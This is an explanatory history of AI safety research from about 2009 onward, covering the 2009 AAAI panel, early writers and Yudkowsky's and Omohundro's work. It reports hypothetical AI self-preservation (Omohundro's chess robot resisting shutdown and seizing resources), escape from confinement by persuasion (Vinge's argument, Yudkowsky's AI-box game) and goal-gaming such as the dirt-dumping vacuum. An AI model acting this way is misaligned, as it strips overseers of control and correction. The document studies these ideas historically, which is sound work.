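# How AI safety research went from the fringe in 2009 to mainstream academic work

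## What is AI safety research, and what would make it mainstream?

AI safety research is work on preventing artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. Some of it deals with systems already in use, which can encourage a vulnerable user's worst ideas or help a criminal break into a computer network. Some deals with a danger that was wholly hypothetical when people first wrote about it: that machines might become more capable than humans and slip out of their control. In 2009 few people spent much time on loss of control. They were a small American non-profit called the Singularity Institute, a handful of philosophers, several of them at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the members of some online forums. Leading AI researchers doubted that the subject deserved attention. In 2026 about one paper in twelve at the main machine-learning conferences was an AI safety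 paper, by the count that the AI Safety Research Tracker project published in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*

### Definitions

The size of the field depends on how it is defined. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes technical research that makes AI "trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", but excludes policy research and narrow systems such as self-driving cars. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) is a history of a smaller field, "AI existential safety", which concerns only risks morally comparable to human extinction or worse. A study of chatbots that affirm users' suicide plans would fit the first definition but not the second. The Tracker team uses another definition, which puts papers on fairness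 and on truthfulness in separate classes. Fairness research mostly belongs to AI ethics, a field with its own conferences that studies discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions.

These choices change the numbers a great deal. The *AI safety* page of Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) lists 11,829 articles with at least one American author from 2019 to 2024. The Tracker's figures for the same years total 585 papers worldwide. The gap is partly because the Tracker covers only three conferences and partly because the two teams defined safety differently.

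Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Suppose a manufacturer scores a robot vacuum cleaner on the amount of dirt it picks up. The robot can raise its score by tipping its bin onto the carpet and vacuuming up the same dirt again, which follows its instructions but leaves the floor no cleaner. Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the Oxford institute, called this kind of failure "perverse instantiation". Burden et al. give the example of a system that ends world hunger by killing people when they become hungry. Designers can change the instruction to close each loophole, but someone has to foresee the loophole first.

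An owner who notices a vacuum cleaner misbehaving can switch it off. The early writers on AI risk had in mind a machine that its owner could not outwit. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity and social skills. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but they do not qualify because they are not single intellects, and they do much worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation in real time. The definition leaves open whether a superintelligence is a computer and whether it is conscious.

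### Ideas before 2009

The worry is older than computers. *Timeline of AI safety* begins with the Golem of Chełm, a seventeenth-century story about a clay servant that obeys commands literally and, in one version, crushes its maker. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler proposed destroying every machine before machines became the dominant form of life. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing expected that thinking machines, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and eventually take control. A year earlier, writing on whether machines could think, he had admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views, but he defended conjecture as a way of finding useful lines of research.

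The statistician I. J. Good supplied the argument that most later writers built on. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, written in 1965, Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In his answer to *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), the magazine Edge's annual question to scientists and thinkers, Bostrom described the process as a loop in which each cycle runs faster than the one before, so that the whole process might take weeks or hours. The argument is weakest on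 speed, because if each improvement is harder to find than the last, a machine could keep improving itself without causing an intelligence explosion.

Good also raised the concern behind his proviso about docility in other writings, which Muehlhauser (2012) traced in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. In 1959 Good wrote that the outcome could be Utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving humans. In 1970 he argued that an off switch might not help because the machine could recommend its own operators, choose older men with no fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He asked for an association to study the matter and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. *Timeline of AI safety* lists no such organisation until the Singularity Institute in 2000.

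Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its popular name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought confining such a machine was hopeless, because a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers will sooner or later give them "helpful advice" that happens to set him free. He thought built-in rules would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. He named human extinction as one possible result. Similar arguments appeared in later decades. Vinge based his on the trend in computer hardware and several analogies.

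The inventor Ray Kurzweil took the singularity to a mass readership with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and he took it as good news. He dated it to 2045 by a calculation that AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs:

- In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ computations per second, and the world spends about $10¹² a year on computing. Each year's new machines therefore add at least 10²⁶ computations per second, which is Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains together.
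- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ computations per second, so one year's new machines have a billion times the capacity of humanity.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, questioned why the break would come at a billion times human capacity when matching human capacity a decade earlier would already be disruptive. It also found the timing of software progress vague. Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, objected that Kurzweil discussed dangerous scenarios for genetic engineering and nanotechnology at length but AI only briefly. His reason was that AI would reflect human values "because it will be us", and Hibbard asked which of us he meant.

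The best-known book on superhuman AI before 2009 was optimistic, and it did little for the subject's reputation among sober-minded readers. Burden et al. recount that the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond the edge of "the visionary fringe" and likened belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture. A Los Angeles Times reviewer thought Kurzweil sounded like "a religious evangelist" (*Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045*). Many of the people interested in these ideas were also involved in transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits through technology, and much of their discussion took place on a mailing list called Extropians. Little of this was in a form that a university department would count as research.

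### How scholars earn standing

Academic standing comes mainly from peer review, in which other specialists read a piece of work and advise whether to publish it. Disciplines differ in which peer-reviewed publications they value most. Philosophers build their reputations through articles in selective journals and books from university presses, and conference talks count for little. In computer science, a conference paper is a finished publication. Researchers submit a full paper by a deadline, several reviewers score it, and acceptance at a leading conference can help a job application more than a journal article.

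The leading conferences in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. According to the Tracker team, they accept between 20 and 30% of submissions to the main track, their central programme. They also host workshops, which are smaller meetings with lighter review, and a workshop paper carries much less weight than a main-track paper. A preprint, a paper that researchers post online without review, has less formal standing than either.

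Counting only journal articles would miss most of what machine-learning researchers do. The 2,328 safety papers that the Tracker team found between 2019 and 2026 are all conference papers. Counting only conference papers would leave out the philosophers, and the Tracker team warns that workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts make up a large part of safety work. Acceptance also shows less than it may seem to, because reviewers can approve the method and novelty of a paper on tricking an image classifier without having any opinion about superintelligence.

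### Four tests of "mainstream"

One test is whether the work appears in leading venues, meaning the main tracks of the three big conferences, respected philosophy journals and the general science journals. For the conferences, a topic's share of accepted papers is a better measure than its total. They accepted 2,701 papers in 2019 and 12,249 in 2025, so a topic whose share stayed the same would have more than quadrupled its output.

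University posts and centres are a second sign that a field is mainstream. A department that appoints a professor makes a long-term commitment to the field, because the professor can supervise doctoral students for decades. A centre is weaker evidence than a permanent post, because donors can fund it and the university can close it, as Oxford did with its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024.

Funding is another test of whether the field is mainstream, and its source matters more than its amount. Ordinary research funders, such as the US National Science Foundation, make proposals compete with other science before reviewers who have no stake in the cause. A philanthropist who already believes that AI threatens humanity does not put proposals through this kind of review. Government bodies set up for AI safety fall in between, because they spend public money but on a subject that politicians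 have already chosen.

The hardest test to pass by organised effort alone is authorship from outside the founding circle, by people whom the early organisations and their donors never employed, trained or paid. A small group can found an institute and fill its seminar room, but it cannot so easily get strangers to spend their careers on its problem. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* lists Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the biggest producers of safety articles. These affiliations suggest outside authorship but don't prove it, since a Stanford student may hold a fellowship from a safety donor. The Tracker team therefore searched papers' acknowledgements as well as their authors' affiliations.

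### Four explanations and what they predict

Perhaps AI safety research grew because the arguments for it got better. If so, we should expect growth a few years after the publications that made the case rigorously, once academics have had time to read and respond to them, even if budgets and technology don't change. Philosophers should be among the first to join, because they specialize in arguments. The AI researchers who join later should cite those publications and work on the problems they pose, such as how to specify a goal or ensure that a machine doesn't resist being switched off.

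A second account credits organised funding and, more generally, field-building, which means deliberately creating a research field through grants, fellowships, courses and conferences. Much of the early money and many of the recruits came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most beneficial causes. If funding drove the growth, papers should follow grants, within a year or so for a fellowship and later for a doctorate, and their authors should be grantees and former fellows. Growth should also falter when a donor disappears, as the FTX Future Fund did after the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in November 2022. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 dataset of events in the field, puts the fund's grants to named AI safety recipients at $18.7 million between February and August of that year.

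If progress in AI itself made safety research mainstream, growth should instead follow jumps in what AI systems can do, especially after 2012, when deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) began to dominate AI, and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Better systems make the danger easier to believe in and give researchers something to experiment on. The new authors should be machine-learning researchers in many countries, with no particular tie to the founders, and they should study whatever current systems let them test.

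The remaining possibility is that the term "AI safety" came to cover more work. Researchers had long studied robustness (keeping a system reliable when its inputs are strange or hostile) and interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network). If they began calling this work AI safety, the count would rise without any change in the research. The papers would come from people who had published similar work under older names, and the growth would shrink once somebody applied a fixed definition to every year. The Tracker team did apply one set of criteria throughout, but the language model that sorted the papers saw only titles and abstracts, so authors who have learned to write "safety" in their abstracts may sway it. Work can also stop being called safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, grew out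 of safety research. *A genealogy of AI safety* puts the yearly number of papers on it at roughly 25 in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, by which time it was standard practice and few people considered it safety work.

Dates alone are not enough to tell these accounts apart. Deep learning took off in 2012, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, and the first large donations followed in 2015, so a rise in papers a few years later fits any of the three. Burden et al. credit both the book and the technology. The comparison will have to rely more on who wrote the papers, who paid for them and what they were about.

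## How did AI researchers regard the danger in 2009?

The best evidence of what leading AI researchers thought about loss of control in 2009 comes from a panel some of them formed to discuss it. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, set up the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008, when he was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies. He explained why in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). He thought that technologists were taking the place of religion, that their ideas resembled the Rapture, and that computer scientists would eventually have to respond to "the rising voice of the technorati".

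AAAI lists 25 panel members, nearly all of them established computer scientists. They included Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon; Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team behind the driverless car Stanley; and Andrew Ng, then a young professor of machine learning. Nobody from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute was on the list. Wallach and Allen (2009) noted in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that their own field, machine ethics, had no representative either. Yet AAAI had asked the panel to respond to a concern that came largely from outsiders. It named Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity in its charge to the members, and asked them to address the "myths and potential realities" behind people's anxieties.

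The members split into three subgroups. David McAllester, of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, chaired the one on the pace and control of AI, Milind Tambe the one on potentially disruptive advances, and David Waltz the one on ethics and law. After months of email and phone calls, 19 members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, on the California coast, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. Several members presented the results at a conference in July. In August, Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell, published an interim report. AAAI's page on the panel does not link to a final report.

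### What the panel concluded

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on control proposed telling the public how unlikely these radical outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted to focus on shorter-term problems that people could do something about.

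The members did not rule out superhuman machines. They agreed unanimously that human-level AI was possible in principle, according to *Smart machines* (Campbell, 2009), a New Scientist article on the July presentation. Their estimates of how long it would take ranged from 20 to 1,000 years.

The panel also broadly agreed that more research would be valuable on how to understand and verify the full range of a complex system's behaviour, so that fewer outcomes came as a surprise. Some members asked for a better definition of "intelligence explosion". Good's argument covers both a machine that transforms itself in an afternoon and one that takes a century, and these would call for very different responses. These members thought technical work on the variants would show how likely and how risky each one was. It is hard to see how the panel could reassure the public about an intelligence explosion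 when some of its own members thought nobody had properly defined it.

### Why most members were calm

Their main reason was the state of the technology. The biologists of 1975 had just learned to modify genetic material and had halted some experiments while they worked out the risks. AI had no such emergency. Horvitz and Selman described its progress as "relatively graceful" and added that AI scientists openly called the pace "somewhat disappointing". According to Campbell, most members doubted that an intelligence explosion would come in the foreseeable future because no existing project looked likely to produce a system that could improve itself. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University pointed out that much AI research produced "idiot-savants", good at one narrow task, and did not aim at general intelligence.

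Slow progress was a good reason not to worry about the next few years. It was a much weaker reason for calm about the long term, which was the panel's subject, because a field's recent pace is little help in predicting an event that may be 20 or 1,000 years away. Slow progress also doesn't show that a highly capable machine would be easy to control once built. Horvitz and Selman did not argue that it would be, but Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who was not on the panel, did. He said that building a reasonably intelligent system was so hard that making it friendly would be relatively easy.

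AI researchers also took the warnings less seriously because of who gave them. Horvitz and Selman associated talk of utopia and catastrophe with futurists, novelists and films. Selman later recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that warnings from people outside AI had seemed too alarmist.

AI researchers also had a professional interest in the public staying calm. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, told The New York Times that scientists should engage the public early, before opposition hardened as it had over genetically modified food. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), a memo for a Stanford programme that grew out of the panel, raised the possibility that anxiety about loss of control would slow or shut down valuable research. This interest is a reason to want to see the reasoning behind the panel's judgement, though it doesn't make the judgement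 wrong.

The members worried about more immediate dangers. They thought a criminal could plant software on a phone to read its owner's messages, listen to calls and learn to impersonate the owner with little human help. "Perhaps the singularity is not the biggest of our worries," Dietterich said. The subgroup on ethics and law asked who would be liable when an autonomous system made a costly mistake, and how dealing with machines that pretended to have feelings would affect people. Mitchell had gone to Asilomar very optimistic about AI and thinking that Kurzweil's predictions were far off. He left wanting to be more outspoken, particularly about how much data others collect on people's private lives.

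### The critics' reply

Readers who took the danger seriously wanted to know why the scientists were comfortable. The interim report is a few pages long and gives little reason beyond the pace of progress. A member of an online forum where people discussed AI risk complained of finding nothing the panel had published to justify its position. Another emailed McAllester to ask whether there had been any progress on "sharing the rationale", as the report had proposed. McAllester answered that many people had supported the wording. He himself thought that nobody should dismiss the possibility of an AI chain reaction in the next few decades, and he added, "I am trying my very hardest to make it happen."

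McAllester had chaired the subgroup on control, so his dissent matters more than most. He had said much the same to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who described their conversation in Computational Complexity's *The Singularity* (2009). McAllester was sure the singularity would happen eventually and thought it could come within a couple of decades. He expected computers to become easy to talk to first, and the chain reaction to come later. Fortnow disagreed because he believed people think in ways computers never can.

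Horvitz's own views were less settled than the report he had signed suggested. He told an interviewer that expecting a virtual receptionist to lead to something that takes over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747. But when asked whether he found the singularity ridiculous, he said no, and that he had mixed feelings. In his slides *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2016) summed up the panel's view of superintelligence as "differences on concerns", which is much milder than the report's "overall skepticism". Opinion in the field had shifted by then, and he may have been attributing later views to the panel. But McAllester's email suggests that the panelists did disagree at the time and that the report played this down.

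In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, Hibbard (2010) disputed the reassurance on different grounds. Even if humans kept control of the machines, he argued, the machines would "not necessarily" serve all humans. They could put masses of people out of work or give a dictator an unbeatable robot army. He expected machines much more intelligent than people within the lifetimes of children already born, and he wanted a public debate about them.

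The economist Robin Hanson was still citing the panel's verdict against alarmism in 2011, when he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's best-known researcher, according to notes in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011). A different group of experts might have reached a different verdict. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) surveyed specialists in artificial general intelligence, a small branch of the field that aimed directly at human-level machines. Most of them expected success fairly soon, and even the most pessimistic gave at least a 10% chance of reaching some milestones within a few decades, according to the summary in h+ Magazine (2010). However, people who think human-level AI is close are more likely to choose to work on it.

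### Safety research that already existed

The fear of superintelligence can fairly be called fringe in 2009, but computer scientists had been publishing research for years on how to stop a machine from doing harm. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington issued what they called a "call to arms" at AAAI's own conference in 1994, and Etzioni later sat on the panel. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) starts from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being, even under orders. It describes a construction robot that fills a pothole as instructed but leaves its steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway, and a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90% and deletes irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up. Both have the same fault as the vacuum cleaner that tips out its dirt.

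Weld and Etzioni worked with planning programs, which search for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal. They added constraints that the plan must respect. A constraint is a logical sentence C, for example "every file is either still on the disk or copied to tape". Let W₀ be the state of the world at the start and Wⱼ its state after the plan's j-th action. A plan satisfies *dont-disturb*(C) when, for every file or other object that C covers:

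if C is true in W₀, then C is true in every Wⱼ.

So the agent need not repair existing violations, but it may not add any. If a plan would delete a paper that has no backup, the planner must either copy the paper to tape first or look for another way to free up space. A weaker constraint, *restore*(C), requires only that C be true again at the end, as when an agent recompresses the files it has opened. The user's orders override *restore*, and *dont-disturb* overrides the user's orders.

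This scheme works only if the agent knows the starting state completely, nothing else changes that state, every action has predictable effects, and someone has listed the harms in advance. Weld and Etzioni presented it as an illustration of the problem and did not claim that it was the right solution. The work appeared at a leading venue and had ordinary scientific funding, some of it from the US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research. Doing this work did not require a fear of superintelligence. In 2016 Etzioni polled AAAI's fellows for MIT Technology Review and argued that the experts did not see it as a threat.

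Others took up the call through software verification, which means proving that a program will always keep to a stated property rather than testing it on examples. Learning makes this difficult because a proof may no longer hold once the program has changed. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), Diana Gordon looked for efficient ways to check whether an agent still had the properties its user wanted after learning something new. The agent would either restrict itself to safe forms of learning or repair any damage afterwards. Existing verification methods could handle very large systems, but none was designed for this quick rechecking. Gordon served on the 2009 panel under the name Diana Spears. *Asimovian Multiagents* (Schurr, Varakantham and colleagues, 2007) applied laws of robotics to teams of humans and software agents, and two of its co-authors, Tambe and Barbara Grosz, also later served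 on the panel. So when the panel asked for research on verification, it was partly asking for more of the work its members already did.

Researchers in machine ethics instead aimed to build machines that could make moral decisions themselves. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines*, published by Oxford University Press shortly before the Asilomar meeting, divided the field into top-down methods, which program an ethical theory into the machine, and bottom-up methods, which let it learn right from wrong by experience. In his 2009 article *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach explained why neither was close to working. A utilitarian robot would have to calculate the effects of its actions on everyone, which would require enormous knowledge of the world and of human psychology. A robot that learned its morals would need to learn far better than any existing program, none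 of which could learn as well as a very young child. He described the field so far as mostly philosophical reflection with a few experiments.

A review of *Moral Machines* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* argued that engineers had made more progress by tackling narrower problems. Ronald Arkin had designed a control system meant to hold military robots to the laws of war, without having to settle on a general theory of ethics. Luís Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya had programmed a single principle, that causing a death as a side effect can be permissible even when causing one as a means to an end is not, and applied it to the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley. The reviewer also doubted that machines needed so much autonomy. A lift, for example, works like a driverless train, but it never faces a trolley problem because its shaft keeps people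 out of its path.

Superintelligence was a marginal topic in this field too. Wallach asked whether society could ensure that advanced AI would be friendly, but he expected near-term research to stick to technology that existed or soon would. He took the fear of superior robots as a sign that people distrusted science.

That fear did appear in one prominent place in mainstream computer science, the standard AI textbook. Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Peter Norvig of Google had ended the first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, in 1995, with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?". Russell recalled in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the section reached no firm conclusions. The third edition, dated 2009, was much more specific. It gave a paragraph or two each to five risks, among them unemployment and a loss of accountability, and three and a half pages to a sixth, that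 success in AI might mean the end of the human race. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, later quoted the passage at length in *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) and reported that 1,200 universities used the book.

They described three ways in which this could happen:

- The system misjudges the state of the world. A missile-defence system might detect an attack that isn't happening and launch a counterattack that kills billions.
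- Its designers give it the wrong goal. A machine built to minimise human suffering would do best to kill everyone at once, since people find ways to suffer even in paradise.
- A system that learns develops behaviour that nobody intended. Russell and Norvig considered this the most serious case, and quoted Good on the intelligence explosion.

They then cited a 2008 paper by Yudkowsky for the view that designers should build in a desire not to harm humans from the start, while allowing for flaws in the design and for changes as the machine learns. Fixed values would not be enough, they explained, because a powerful machine built in 1800 with the morals of its day would now be fighting to bring back slavery. But a machine that revised its own values might be no safer, since it could observe that humans kill insects partly because insect brains are primitive, and apply the same reasoning to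 humans. They also cited a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, a former computer science professor, for the idea that even a chess program could endanger society. They concluded that any program able to learn and alter itself needs safeguards.

This discussion was a small part of a textbook of more than a thousand pages, and much of it reported other people's arguments. Russell and Norvig did not put the alignment problem in the introduction, in their own voice, until the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* in 2020. At least one forum reader doubted that Yudkowsky had proposed the "checks and balances" that Russell and Norvig attributed to him. Still, from 2009 a student could come across the idea in an ordinary AI course, with references to follow up. Neither of the two 2008 papers had appeared in a journal.

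## What did Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute contribute, and why was so little of it in journals?

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote one of the two 2008 papers that Russell and Norvig cited. He had no university degree and worked for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit he had co-founded in July 2000, at the age of 20, with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, who supplied the money. The founders wanted to build advanced AI soon. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute stated in its tax filings that its purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It spent two years working on a programming language for this purpose before cancelling the project in 2003.

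Over the same years Yudkowsky came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. This undermined the original plan, because building a superintelligence as soon as possible makes sense only if intelligence brings goodness with it, and is dangerous otherwise. The institute changed its mission statement in 2007. *Timeline of AI safety* describes the change as a move from creating friendly AI to reducing the risk of unfriendly AI.

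### Friendly AI and what it should do

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a nearly 300-page document on the institute's website, defined Friendly AI as the "production of human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. Yudkowsky ruled out any method that relied on the machine being stupid or misinformed, because such a method would stop working once the machine improved. As a precaution, he also assumed that nobody could confine the machine by force.

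Yudkowsky used a role-playing game to try to show how confining an AI might fail. He played an AI locked in a box, and a volunteer played the guard, who could talk to it and decide whether to let it out. Two guards released him in 2002 and a third in 2005. He kept the conversations secret, so other researchers learned that some guards will open the box but couldn't examine what was said.

A Friendly machine also had to cope with mistaken instructions. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer, so a Friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and direct cars to it, whatever its programmers believed. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a way to handle the harder case, in which people want different things.

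"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky used "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew the facts, and extended the idea to all of humanity. He argued that a superintelligence should do what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer growing up together.

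The machine would predict what each person would want under those conditions and act where the predictions agreed. It would give less weight to a prediction that was uncertain or self-contradictory, or that the person would find incomprehensible today. A firm wish held by 10% of humanity might therefore outweigh a confused one held by 60%. The machine would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the predictions were too chaotic, it would call a programmer or shut itself down.

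Yudkowsky thought the harder problem, which had to be solved first, was building a machine that reliably pursued the goal its designers had chosen. He warned that a machine trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The proposal also assumes that people's wishes would converge if they knew more, and they might not. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, suggests that nearly everyone might object to being turned into paperclips while still disagreeing about other things. Yudkowsky considered the paper obsolete almost as soon as it was out, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He had joked in the paper's introduction that it would stay current until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, and then added that the insight had taken two days.

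### The two papers of 2008

Yudkowsky's case first appeared with an academic publisher in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press volume that Bostrom co-edited. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) explained that he had to rely on his own analysis because there were "no existing major works to cite".

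Yudkowsky thought the greatest danger was false confidence, because researchers who wrongly believed they could build a friendly machine would switch it on, while those who knew they couldn't would hold back. He blamed much of this confidence on the habit of imagining other minds as human. He cited an experiment in which the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil told people stories about a computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. When people retold the stories, they tended to describe the computer as though it had human limitations. Yudkowsky argued that two AI designs might differ more than a person differs from a petunia, so human instincts were a poor guide to what either would do.

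In the chapter, Yudkowsky distinguished two kinds of failure. Designers might choose the wrong goal, or they might choose a good one but build a system that pursues something else once conditions change. His example of the second was a story, possibly apocryphal, about a neural network that seemed to have learned to spot camouflaged tanks. It had actually learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the photographs of tanks had been taken on cloudy days. Machine-learning researchers now study this kind of failure extensively.

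Yudkowsky also used Hibbard's 2001 proposal for superintelligent machines as an example of technical failure. In *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates a system's motives from its means, with one type of neural network. Colin Allen, who co-wrote *Moral Machines*, published a reply to Yudkowsky's chapter *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2012). He compared its advice to "buy low, sell high", which is correct but no help to an engineer. The chapter opens with the same sentence as the 2006 draft, and Allen pointed out that Yudkowsky cited nothing more recent than 2004, although others had since proposed specific designs for well-behaved machines.

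The second paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), appeared in the proceedings of a conference on artificial general intelligence. Steve Omohundro, who worked at Self-Aware Systems rather than the institute, argued that sufficiently advanced AI of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless designers counteract them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) was a robot built only to play chess.

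The argument starts from consistency. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever and never be better off by his own standards. By a theorem of economics, an agent avoids such traps only if it acts as though it gave every outcome *o* a number U(*o*), its utility, and chose the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

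P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent takes action *a*. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to remove their own inconsistencies and so come to behave this way.

Now let U be the number of chess games the robot plays. Suppose it will play 1,000 more if it stays on and none if its owner unplugs it, and that resistance succeeds with probability *p*. The expected utility is 0 if it gives in and 1,000*p* if it resists. The robot therefore has a reason to resist even if *p* is small, although nobody programmed it to fear death. It also has a reason to acquire more computers and energy, because they would let it play more chess, and to stop anyone from changing U, because it would play less chess if it valued draughts instead.

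This follows for the robot as described, but the theorem doesn't show that every advanced AI will resemble it. A program that answers questions and has no goals for the outside world might never face the choice. Mark Waser, another researcher at the time, argued that intelligent systems would tend towards ethical behaviour. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro recalled that he had expected people to respond by working on safe designs, but that some audience members had instead stood up, red in the face, and screamed at him. At an AAAI conference workshop in 2016, two of the institute's researchers presented a mathematical model in which simple agents did have such drives.

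### Summits and LessWrong

The institute reached far more people through its events and websites than through these papers. From 2006 to 2012 it held an annual Singularity Summit, the first in cooperation with Stanford. The investor Peter Thiel helped pay for the Summits and had matched $100,000 of donations to the institute in 2005–06. He and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, became two of the main funders of early AI safety work. The Summits also gave academics a place to discuss the subject, and the philosopher David Chalmers turned his 2009 talk into a journal article. But the Summits tied the subject more closely to transhumanism, and the *San Francisco Chronicle* called the first one a coming-out party for the movement.

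Yudkowsky looked for recruits online by writing almost daily essays on reasoning between 2006 and 2009, first for Overcoming Bias, where Robin Hanson also wrote, and then for LessWrong, a forum that grew out of it. He thought humanity might get only one attempt at superintelligence, so the people working on it could not rely on learning from their mistakes. He also debated Hanson on the blogs, who expected a much slower and more gradual transition than Yudkowsky did. The institute later published their exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

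Luke Muehlhauser was one of these recruits. He had been interested in the philosophy of religion, and thought the singularity was "kinda silly" until he read Good, Yudkowsky and Chalmers. He quit his job in IT after the institute accepted him as a visiting fellow, and was running the institute by the end of 2011.

### The debate over journals

Early in 2011, Muehlhauser told LessWrong readers that he had read about 80% of the literature on machine ethics and that it had not caught up with where Yudkowsky had been in 2001. He thought one reason was that the institute, after ten years, had no papers in established peer-reviewed journals. He argued that publishing there would reassure donors, make the institute look less like a cult, and bring useful criticism, and perhaps also help from specialists who had no time for work that had not passed review.

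He used the paper on extrapolated volition to show what would have to change. In the two-box example, Yudkowsky had invented a term for something philosophers already discussed. They would say that Fred desires the diamond as an end and box A as a means, and that he is wrong about the means. They would call what he would choose if he knew the facts his "informed desire", a subject they had already written about extensively.

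The new vocabulary also blurred a distinction. Yudkowsky used "extrapolation" both for correcting Fred's beliefs and for working out what Fred would want if he grew into a different person. Correcting Fred's beliefs leaves his end the same, since he wanted the diamond all along, but growing into a different person changes his ends. For example, Fred might want to kill a man called Steve out of hatred, but be horrified by the idea if he hated less, even if he learned nothing new about Steve. Philosophers separate the two cases because it is much easier to justify giving people what they already want than what some improved version of them would want. Muehlhauser thought a journal would expect Yudkowsky to draw this distinction and cite the relevant work. Other changes were simpler, such as replacing "spread" with "uncertainty" and "muddle" with "inconsistency".

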